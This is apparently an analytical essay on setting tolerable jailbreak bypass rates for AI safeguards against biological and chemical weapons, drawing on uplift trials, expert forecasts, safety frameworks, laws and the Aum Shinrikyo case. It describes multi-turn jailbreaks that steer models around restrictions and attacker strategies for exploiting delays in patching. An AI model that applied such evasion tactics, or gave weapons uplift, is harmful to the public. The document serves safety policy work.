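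This model treats safeguards as delaying attackers and has no bypass rate, because enough effort can defeat any safeguard. To measure the delay, experts write a set of requests that someone following a particular route to harm would make, and a red team (people paid to defeat the safeguards) tries to get them answered. The developer records how many hours each red-teamer spends getting each answer, and adds time for the accounts they would have lost to bans. It then assumes that an attacker makes the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and reaches the same chance of success, but later.

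Suppose, for illustration, that a novice needs 100 answers and makes five requests a day, so the work takes 20 days without safeguards. If bypassing the safeguards adds half a day per answer, the work takes 70 days. If half of all novices would persist for 20 days but only one in twenty for 70, the safeguards cut the number who finish by a factor of ten. In the basic formula, that is equivalent to a bypass rate of about 1 in 10, even though everyone who persists eventually gets every answer.

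Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure in which novices start their attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak then appears that defeats all the safeguards. Risk climbed as people who were already partway through began to make faster progress. With the example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold. The hypothetical developer promises to fix a dangerous failure within one month, by repairing the safeguards or restricting access to the assistant, so the risk stays below the threshold.

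Both numbers are illustrative. Clymer and colleagues call the one month arbitrary, and the three months depends on how long attempts take and how far below the threshold the risk was initially. A developer already close to the threshold would have much less time. The simulation also assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak is widely shared.

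The most doubtful assumption for this purpose is that attackers make a fixed number of requests per day and would gain little from making more. An attacker who expects the developer to repair the safeguards has good reason to ask everything at once and save the answers. Some questions only come up when an experiment goes wrong, but a capable model could probably list many of the likely problems beforehand. The time a developer has to make the repair therefore depends on how much of the model's help is general instruction, which an attacker can store, and how much is troubleshooting.

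For harms that take only days or a few requests, Clymer and colleagues say the developer probably couldn't respond quickly enough, and they leave the problem open. In that case the developer has to go back to counting minutes, and depends even more on safeguards that fail on different attempts.

### Expected harm or a cap on catastrophe

A certain loss of $100 million and a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $10 trillion have the same expected harm. An insurer with unlimited money could treat them as equal, but a society hit by a pandemic can't spread the loss over 100,000 years. The formula also needs *D*, which is very hard to estimate for heavy-tailed harms such as pandemics.

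The alternative is to limit the chance that any catastrophe happens at all. If each attempt succeeds independently, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe due to the model is

1 − (1 − b × s)^N

which is very close to N × b × s when that number is small. For a cap of *p* per year, the bypass rate must satisfy

b ≤ p / (N × s)

With ten attempts a year and *s* at 1%, a cap of 1 in 100,000 gives the same limit as before, 1 in 10,000. A cap of 1 in a million would tighten the limit to 1 in 100,000. The calculation no longer includes *D*, so it requires a definition of catastrophe but not an estimate of the average harm from a pandemic.

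A single cap is simple, but it applies equally to an attack that kills a hundred thousand people and one that kills a billion, and it doesn't cover attacks just below its severity threshold. Several caps at different severities would deal with this, for example 1 in 10,000 a year for attacks that kill more than a thousand people and 1 in a million a year for attacks that kill more than ten million.

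A cap on the chance of any bypass can also be misleading when failures are correlated. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year and the average bypass rate is 1%. If the failures are independent, at least one attempt gets through in about 63% of years. If they all come from a shared jailbreak that appears in one year out of a hundred, that figure falls to 1%, but all 100 attempts get through in the year the jailbreak appears. Both cases average one bypass a year. The cap would make the shared jailbreak look far safer, although a hundred attacks in one year could overwhelm hospitals and investigators that might have coped with one.

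A cap on the chance of at least one success is useless for scams, because with millions of attempts that chance is practically 100% every year under any safeguard. Expected harm works well for scams, because with so many small losses the actual total will be close to the expected total. It makes sense to use expected harm for fraud and routine cybercrime, and a cap for biological attacks and perhaps the rarest cyberattacks. A developer could also calculate both and apply whichever gives the lower bypass rate.

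### Who chooses the tolerance

A tenfold change in *T* moves the requirement as much as a tenfold change in the number of terrorists, but developers can't determine by experiment what *T* should be. Companies currently choose it themselves, mostly without giving a number. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, commits the company not to release a model if the risk left after safeguards exceeds "acceptable levels". OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm, adds safety margins and writes down why it finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework describes in some detail what a model must be able to do to reach each risk tier, but gives no figure for the acceptable amount of harm or chance of catastrophe.

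Other companies are no more precise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" without giving a way to measure them. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company might have a more exact private tolerance, but outsiders couldn't hold the company to it.

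Stelling and colleagues argue that a company should state its tolerance as a probability together with a severity, which is the same thing as a cap. A company that doesn't state one still has a tolerance implied by its choice of safeguards, and the basic formula can be used to calculate it. With the invented pandemic inputs, a developer that releases a model with a bypass rate of 1% has accepted $10 billion a year of expected harm, even if nobody at the company calculated it. An explicit number would also make it obvious if the company later relaxed its standards.

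There is a good case against letting developers choose the tolerance. A company earns money from a model that answers more questions, while the victims of a pandemic would mostly be people who never used the model and had no say. Developers do have information that a regulator lacks, and a very low tolerance hurts researchers whose harmless questions the safeguards block. But knowing a classifier's failure rate doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much risk the public should bear. It would be more sensible for a government to set the tolerance and for developers to show that they meet it.

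Any limit on the total risk society will tolerate also has to be shared among all developers. If ten companies each accepted a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 1 in 10,000. Dividing the total equally wouldn't quite solve this, because attackers will go to whichever model is easiest to misuse, and one careless company could face most of the attempts.

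The best argument for the companies' vagueness is that precise numbers can give false confidence. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that very conservative estimates could lead to repeated false alarms. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, deals with training rather than misuse, but it similarly notes that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. These difficulties are a reason to publish the estimated risk as a range, but a weaker reason not to publish a tolerance, because a company chooses how much risk to accept rather than measuring it.

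### What the legal definitions leave out

Lawmakers have so far specified how large a harm must be to count, but not how likely it must be. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from "a single incident". New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds and also specifies "a single incident". It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. OpenAI's governance framework, which the company wrote partly to comply with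 such laws, also refers to a single incident.

Neither law sets a maximum probability for such an incident. According to a second analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, from September 2025, developers only have to describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, without meeting any particular standard. Each company can therefore take the severity for a cap from the law but has to choose the probability itself. With a tolerance of $100 million a year, a $1 billion incident would be acceptable about once every ten years.

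The words "a single incident" exclude harm spread across many incidents, however large the total. If a model helped scammers take $5,000 each from 400,000 people in one year, the victims would lose $2 billion, twice the legal threshold, but the harm wouldn't count because no incident would cost more than $5,000. A cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property would count if an AI agent carried it out without supervision, although a calculation of expected harm would treat the two totals as equal.

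The Californian and New York definitions may also exclude scams run by people, because they cover cyberattacks and theft only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who directs the model throughout is providing oversight, so even a single enormous cyberattack could fall outside the definitions. By contrast, they cover chemical and biological weapons when the model gives a human expert-level assistance. Both laws also exclude information that is already public in a substantially similar form, which is roughly the case where *s* is zero.

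California nearly adopted a broader rule. The July 2025 draft set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion and applied it to "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). It also covered models that could assist in a cyberattack. A gang that used a model to defraud 400,000 people might have counted as one scheme, although 400,000 unconnected scams would not. Legislators later narrowed several definitions in response to opponents of the bill. Neither final law defines "incident", so a court might decide that a coordinated campaign is one incident. The removal of "scheme" makes that reading harder to defend.

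Companies can set the bar higher still. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so very widespread fraud could in principle qualify, but only if losses reached at least a hundred times the legal threshold. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the worst risks would get proportionate attention, and that its safeguards also address lesser harms. The company was revising the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so the definition may have changed.

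A developer that used these definitions to decide which misuse needs a safeguard would have no target for fraud, however large the total losses. It has to choose that tolerance separately, as a yearly sum across all victims. A law about catastrophes doesn't have to cover every harm, and there are reasons for it to single out large incidents. They can overwhelm emergency services, deaths can't be reversed the way financial losses can be repaid, and fraud was already illegal long before AI models existed.

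## Setting the level for biological weapons

Biological weapons require the strictest safeguards of the four domains because a contagious agent spreads without further effort from the attacker and cannot be recalled once it is circulating. There is no clear limit on the deaths it could cause, short of the world's population.

This argument applies only to agents that pass from person to person. A toxin, like a chemical weapon, harms roughly the people exposed to it. But many questions about growing and handling microbes are the same for contagious and non-contagious agents, so a classifier can't easily apply a looser standard to the non-contagious ones. It therefore makes sense to base the level of safeguards for most of the domain on the worst case.

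### Anthropic's 2025 standard

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of what counts as strict enough in practice. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, was the company's set of protections for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy required these protections to make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" such a model.

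The phrase contains no failure rate, and Anthropic decided against adding one because it thought nobody could yet estimate the risk with confidence. It took the phrase to require identifying the most likely routes by which a model could help someone obtain and use a weapon, and putting significant obstacles on those routes. It rejected stricter readings that would demand perfect safeguards or cover very unlikely routes. When Anthropic made the commitment, almost anyone could find a working universal jailbreak, and the company mainly aimed to end that.

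The policy also sets seven criteria.

| Criterion | What Anthropic had to show | What it offered in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | It had mapped the ways someone could cause a catastrophe with the model | Details kept internal |
| Defence in depth | Later layers catch what earlier ones miss | Refusal training, classifiers on requests and answers, and later monitoring |
| Red-teaming | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently | Tests of earlier and pre-release classifiers, and a bounty of up to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks |
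| Rapid remediation | It finds and fixes jailbreaks before they meaningfully raise the risk | Classifier adjustments, often within 1–10 days |
| Monitoring | It has decided in advance what evidence would show that the risk is acceptable | A list of changes to watch for and a review at least once a year |
| Trusted users | Customers with fewer safeguards face equivalent controls | Manual vetting, security requirements and monitoring |
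| Third-party environments | The other criteria also hold on partners' platforms | Details kept internal |

Outsiders therefore can't check two of the seven, including the threat model that the rest depends on. Anthropic did publish its main assumption, that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. This is why it concentrated on universal jailbreaks that leave the model's answers detailed and accurate. It acknowledged that someone might instead get a useful plan quickly and carry it out alone, but provisionally left that case out of its main analysis.

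Anthropic also ran a trial to measure how much a jailbroken model helps. It divided 24 people with technical backgrounds but no biology experience into three groups of eight and gave them up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, another had a model with no safeguards, and the third had a safeguarded model and a tool that applied a jailbreak developed by an expert. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

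The group with the unsafeguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, even though it was given an extra day because of technical problems. In the formula, attempts that used this jailbreak would count towards *b*, but *s* would be close to zero. However, with eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Anthropic also warned against assuming that other jailbreaks damage the answers as much.

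Anthropic judged its safeguards sufficient mainly because it expected good public jailbreaks to be rare and short-lived. Red-teamers had found only a few, and researchers with legitimate needs could apply for an exemption instead of looking for a jailbreak. The bounty and hired monitoring of black markets would help the company learn of new ones. It could train a replacement classifier in 30–40 minutes and evaluate it in an hour or two, although deploying it might take days. In one test, training on variations of earlier attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Anthropic thought other routes, such as privately held jailbreaks, abuse of a trusted customer's access and theft of the model's weights, were each unlikely.

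Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available for at most one day in every five to ten. If attackers waited for those days, the average bypass rate would be 10–20%, which is at least a thousand times the limit of 1 in 10,000 in the invented pandemic example. Anthropic's argument therefore relies heavily on attackers needing long access. Someone who needs 40 separate days of help and can get it one day in ten will take more than a year, but someone who can ask every important question in a day may only have to wait a week or two. ASL-3 made universal jailbreaks much harder to get, but it offers much less assurance against a patient attacker who needs the model only briefly.

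### Current models and Cisco's tests

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1, like Mythos 5, had reached the CB-1 threshold for known weapons. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2 because it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. The company therefore gave Fable 5.1, the generally available version, the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for that decision, points out that the decision depends mostly on evaluations by people, which may have involved fewer than ten experts. A few people's opinions may therefore determine the level of protection.

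OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). This is a sensible way to lower the bypass rate among likely attackers without refusing more questions from everyone else, if the flags identify the right people.

Outside tests suggest that the safeguards on many models are far from the pandemic limit. In July 2026, Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns by gradually steering around the restrictions (Constantin, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, 2026). The headline gave success rates of up to 88%, but Cisco had published the same figure two months earlier for attacks on all subjects, so it is probably not the success rate for biology.

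In the earlier study, *Proprietary Problems* (2026), Conley and Chang made 6,986 attacks on 15 models, adapting their prompts as each conversation went on. Success rates ranged from 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% for a version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. These rates combine categories from hate speech to murder, most with only about five attacks per model, which is too few to compare models on a single subject. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the extra filters that products may have, and deliberately included prompts that were likely to succeed.

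Some models fail much more often in conversations than on single prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2.19% of single prompts but 11.16% of attacks over several turns, and the rates for GPT-5.4 were 2.74% and 24.68%. The Nova models did better in conversations. Someone working on a weapon would have many conversations, so a developer that tests only single questions could estimate *b* at a fraction of its true value.

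### Trials with novices

According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This result measures the model's knowledge, whereas *s* depends on what a person can do with the model's help.

AI models help novices substantially with biology work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had several AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. Of the 57 participants, 47 had technical backgrounds and programming experience, and 10 came from non-technical fields. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they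 beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had an expert score. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so a more skilful user might have got more out of them.

A fourfold gain in accuracy doesn't make *s* fourfold, because someone still has to do the laboratory work. If a model raised the chance of producing a sound plan from 10% to 42%, but only one planner in fifty could carry it out, the model would add about 0.6 percentage points to the chance of success.

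The best evidence on laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

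Taken at face value, that puts *s* at or below zero. But only nine people finished, and the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, this gives an *s* of about 2 percentage points for the laboratory stage, with a plausible range of −2 to +9. Participants with models also tended to get further through the steps, even when they didn't finish.

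For a whole weapons project, *s* should be smaller, because the participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into a continuous process. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and use a newer model. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case.

A newer trial adds little evidence about *s*. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The sample was small, one participant's result was an outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Comparing two models also can't show how much either helps beyond an internet search.

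### From expert forecasts to a bypass rate

Forecasts are less direct than trials, but they cover the whole path from a model's answer to an epidemic. They also estimate *N* × *s* as a single number, which avoids counting attackers.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a scenario in which AI enables an extra 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and this increase gives an *N* × *s* of 0.0085. GovAI estimates the added harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, and values that harm at about $100 billion a year. If the most harm we would tolerate is $100 million a year, the highest acceptable bypass rate is 1 in 1,000.

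A larger survey gives a similar answer. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If this increase of 1.2 percentage points represents the risk without effective safeguards, *N* × *s* is 0.012. Capping the yearly chance of an epidemic due to the model at 1 in 100,000 would then require a bypass rate of at most 1 in 1,200.

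There is good reason to think these forecasts are too high. Before Hong and colleagues released their results, the institute asked forecasters to predict them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports median forecasts that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish, a gain of 15 percentage points. There was no gain. Most forecasters then lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak, but only slightly.

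GovAI's scenario assumes a gain of 10 percentage points in the ability to make a virus, while the pooled estimate from the trial is about 2 points. If the risk shrinks in proportion, the expected harm falls to about $20 billion a year and the limit loosens to about 1 in 200. But the trial's estimate is for mid-2025 models, and expected harm depends on the average of the plausible values, which depends mostly on the high ones. A limit of about 1 in 1,000 therefore seems a reasonable starting point for help with contagious agents. This is ten times looser than the limit in the invented example and a hundred times stricter than the one day in ten that Anthropic expected in 2025.

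### Are skill, materials and intent the real barriers?

Many people think jailbreaks matter much less than this suggests, because a lack of information is not what stops most would-be attackers. Experts quoted by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argue that making a working agent still requires specialised knowledge, controlled materials and repeated hands-on experiments. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, had money and trained scientists but still failed with biological weapons. Also, few people want to cause a pandemic.

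Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that people overrate tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and argue that AI models can put the elements of such success into words. Materials and services are also easier to get than they were. According to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), companies sell synthetic DNA directly to consumers, and private laboratories take on outsourced work.

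The trial by Hong and colleagues supports the objection in one important way. Models that beat experts on written tests did not help more novices finish the laboratory work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading instructions.

But the detailed results support this objection less well. In the internet group, 55% of participants managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard without a mentor. In the group with models, 69% did, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave participants incorrect sequences and reagents. These were errors of information, which better models can correct. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology and software, leading AI agents matched or exceeded human experts.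 One of OpenAI's smaller models also wrote and ran a procedure that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot, so some of the manual work may not need a skilled person either.

None of these trials tests the other two barriers. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials, and their participants had no intention of harming anyone. Evidence about intent comes from developers' records. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons or make poisons in the year or so after summer 2025. Most were probably curious or testing the model, so their number is a poor estimate of *N*.

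Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted five cases of research that could have supported biological weapons, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Two involved research that enhances dangerous viruses. Anthropic did not take the cases as a sign of imminent attacks, but it concluded that state actors of concern carry out significant dual-use research and routinely evade its access controls.

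These people already have laboratories, materials and practical skill, so the objection hardly applies to them. They could also gain more from a model than novices do. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that even basic university training may help people get more from a model, because trained users ask more precise questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. A trial with novices can't determine how large *s* is for this group.

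The objection is therefore best read as a claim about *s* and *N*. Practical barriers make both smaller, and the trial suggests that forecasters underestimated those barriers for novices. That could justify moving from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. But *N* × *s* would have to be 200 times smaller than in GovAI's scenario to justify the 1 in 5 that was enough for scams in the invented example, and nothing in the trials supports so large a reduction.

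### What downstream defences can contribute

Downstream defences also loosen the limit, because they reduce other terms in the formula. Screening DNA orders reduces *s* by stopping some attackers from getting material. Disease surveillance and vaccines reduce *D*. The table starts from a limit of 1 in 1,000 and uses invented figures for how well each defence works.

| Defence | Assumed effect | Highest tolerable bypass rate |
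|---|---|---|
| None | — | 1 in 1,000 |
| DNA-order screening | Stops nine in ten attempts that would otherwise succeed | 1 in 100 |
| Disease surveillance | Cuts deaths to a quarter | 1 in 250 |
| Vaccines | Halve the deaths | 1 in 500 |
| All three | Cut expected harm by a factor of 80 | About 1 in 13 |

The surveillance figure assumes that an outbreak doubles every week and that health authorities detect it two weeks sooner, so there are a quarter as many infections when they begin to respond. Deaths would fall by the same proportion only if the response then worked equally well. Vaccines help less if the pathogen is new, since many people may die before enough doses are ready.

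Screening looks the most powerful, but its benefit depends on nearly every supplier taking part. If nine suppliers in ten screen their orders and attackers know which one doesn't, screening stops almost none of them. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, found gaps in US screening rules as recently as September 2026. Screening and model safeguards can also fail together. Bettelheim and Owens report that researchers have warned that AI models can design genetic sequences that screening software misses, so someone with access to such a model might get past both.

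Experts still expect DNA screening and AI safeguards to work well together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, measures that included both brought the forecast risk almost back to the original 0.3%, according to the Longterm Wiki. A developer can't work out from this figure how much of the reduction came from screening alone, which it would need to know before loosening its own safeguards.

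Public health preparation may also reduce the number of attempts. A RAND study described in Owens (2026), *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, counts it as deterrence, presumably because an attack that doctors can contain is less attractive. RAND proposes nine measures in all, including limits on access to sensitive data and materials. A developer should count only the measures that are already working. If it relaxes its classifiers because it expects a screening law and the law never passes, it will have accepted ten times the risk it intended.

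### The cost to legitimate biology

Strict safeguards block a lot of useful work. Constantin reported that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. When Fable 5 came out, the blogger Zvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the range of biology questions that sent users to a weaker model was "sometimes comically" broad. Quick repairs can make this worse. In Anthropic's 2025 test, the training that cut later attacks to 0.53% also raised false positives on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

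These drawbacks put pressure on developers to loosen their safeguards. The Decoder reports that OpenAI executives told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. The concern is legitimate, partly because blocking work on vaccines and outbreaks could weaken the defences that keep *D* down.

Access for vetted researchers, such as Anthropic's programme for Mythos, avoids much of this conflict. RAND's lead author proposes similar tiered access for the biological datasets most open to misuse. But people can get past vetting with false or stolen credentials. Anthropic thinks safe access will require evidence about both the account and the institution behind it, and it keeps monitoring trusted customers after approving them.

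Vetting also takes time, which researchers may not have in an emergency. Public health agencies are easy to identify, so developers could approve them before the next outbreak.

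## Setting the level for chemical weapons

A chemical agent doesn't reproduce, so killing ten times as many people takes roughly ten times as much of it, or a much better way of delivering it. But a single attack can kill many people, so the tolerable bypass rate should fall between those for pandemics and scams. The exact rate depends largely on how many people an average successful attack would kill.

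### Aum Shinrikyo

The most informative case is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, because it tried to make both biological and chemical weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs both programmes, partly from interviews with imprisoned members. After a humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary elections, the cult decided to hasten the apocalypse it predicted. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

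Aum Shinrikyo tried biological weapons first. In 1990, members sprayed what they believed was botulinum toxin near two US naval bases, Narita airport and the parliament building. Danzig and colleagues estimate that the cult produced about 450 tonnes of the liquid, yet nobody seems to have become ill, not even a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned. The cult's anthrax attacks in 1993 also failed, probably because it never had a strain that could cause disease.

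The chemical programme did better. In 1993, a member with a master's degree in chemistry made a small amount of sarin, a nerve agent, after learning mainly from published literature. The cult then built a plant designed to make 70 tonnes. The United Nations later put the plant's cost at $30 million, and as many as 100 members worked there, but it never produced any sarin. The sarin for both of the cult's major attacks came from a laboratory.

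In June 1994, a sarin attack on judges in the city of Matsumoto killed eight people and injured 200. The attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13. The official count of 6,252 injured consists mainly of people who sought compensation, and Danzig and colleagues think probably only hundreds were seriously injured. The cult had prepared the Tokyo attack within days because it expected a police raid, and the sarin was only about half as strong as in Matsumoto. One participant believed the cult had been a few years away from mass production. The Tokyo death toll may therefore understate what a similar group could do with more time.

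The members' accounts are also incomplete. They recalled only failures with VX, another nerve agent, but Japan's Ministry of Justice lists a murder with VX in December 1994.

The programmes differed partly because of luck in recruitment. The chemist was talented, while the head of the biological programme had trained on viruses but was working with bacteria. Danzig and colleagues also give reasons that would apply to other groups. Growing microbes takes more hands-on skill, whereas a trained chemist can "follow the recipe", as Danzig put it in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Ordinary businesses buy many of the same chemicals. A chemist can also check the strength of a sample within an hour, while a biologist may need long animal tests and still not know which step went wrong.

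Delivery was difficult in both programmes. The cult's first sarin truck caught fire during an attack and badly poisoned one of the attackers. A military analyst quoted in *Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors* (Lucey, 2021) considers delivery the critical hurdle for chemical weapons, because the materials are relatively accessible.

None of this shows how Aum would have done with an AI model. To keep its programmes secret, the cult gave the work to trusted members and rarely asked outsiders why something had failed. A model could have offered a second opinion without the cult having to recruit an expert. This might have helped the biologists most, since the chemist had already managed with books. Brent and McKelvey argue that models can put practical skill into words, which also suggests that a model could have helped, but the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues did no better in the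 laboratory with models than without.

Aum is also a single, very strange case. Bleek attributes its biological failures as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might succeed even without AI. But a lone attacker would lack the cult's money and private land. Lucey compared Aum with the Islamic State and concluded that chemical weapons efforts become more likely when a group has a safe place to work, which an AI model can't provide.

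### From a death toll to a bypass rate

Suppose that 20 groups or individuals attempt a chemical attack each year, a model adds 5 percentage points to each one's chance of success, and a successful attack kills 100 people. If each death counts as $10 million, the model's expected harm without safeguards is $1 billion a year. With a tolerance of $100 million a year, the highest tolerable bypass rate is 1 in 10. These inputs are invented, and the table shows how the tolerable rate changes when only the death toll changes.

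| Average deaths per successful attack | Expected yearly harm with no safeguards | Highest tolerable bypass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13, as in Tokyo | $130 million | About 3 in 4 |
| 100 | $1 billion | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000 | $10 billion | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | $100 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

Chemical weapons would need the 1 in 1,000 level that seemed reasonable for contagious agents only if attacks killed at least 10,000 people on average. Even Aum's deadliest attack killed far fewer.

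Counting only deaths makes the first row too lenient. Some survivors of the Tokyo attack still had problems with memory and movement more than seven years later. If 500 people were seriously injured and each injury counted as $1 million (both invented figures), the harm from a Tokyo-sized attack would rise from $130 million to $630 million, and the limit would tighten to about 1 in 6.

The average also depends on rare, very large attacks, but less than for pandemics. Suppose that 90% of successful attacks kill 10 people, 9% kill 100 and 1% kill 5,000. The average is 68 deaths, most of them from the largest attacks, and the limit is about 1 in 7. If the largest attacks killed 10,000 instead, the average would be 118 and the limit about 1 in 12. Doubling the worst case therefore makes the limit less than twice as strict. For a contagious agent, the worst case could be thousands of times larger.

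These inputs imply one extra successful attack a year if the model has no safeguards. That estimate is pessimistic, because the data used by Clauset and colleagues contain only about one chemical or biological attack with casualties every two years. But the 1 in 10 limit allows an extra attack that kills 100 people about once a decade. Each such attack would exceed the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's law on catastrophic risk, so a government might reasonably want a stricter limit.

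Limiting the chance of the largest attacks would require stricter safeguards. If 1% of successful attacks kill more than a thousand people, the yearly chance of such an attack without safeguards is about 1 in 100. Reducing it to 1 in 10,000 requires a bypass rate of at most 1 in 100. A target bypass rate between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 therefore seems sensible for chemical weapons, with the stricter end for help that would make a very large attack possible.

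### What the uplift tests measured

Developers have tested chemical uplift much less than biological uplift. The best recent evidence is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights of a model that Amazon had not yet released. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The chemical part involved 137 people who had taken at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but had no degree in it. Participants planned an attack by a lone person with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties.

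One group planned with the model from the start and another used only the internet. A third group planned with the internet on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if a score rose by at least 10% of its scale and the rise was statistically significant, both for new plans and for revised ones.

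The model gave no material uplift for chemical weapons. It didn't improve the science in the plans, but it came close to the threshold for improving the operational side of existing plans, such as avoiding the police.

A model could pass this test and still add enough risk to need a safeguard. On a scale from 0 to 100%, the smallest rise that could count as material is 10 percentage points, twice the *s* of 5 points in the example above. The graders gave the chemical plans made with the model an average chance of about 11% of causing mass casualties. *s* includes only what the model added to that chance, so on this estimate it can't be more than about 11 points. With the other invented inputs unchanged, the bypass rate could be at most about 1 in 22 if *s* were 11 points, and 1 in 2 if *s* were 1 point. The grades are also only expert opinions about written plans, since nobody could carry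 the plans out.

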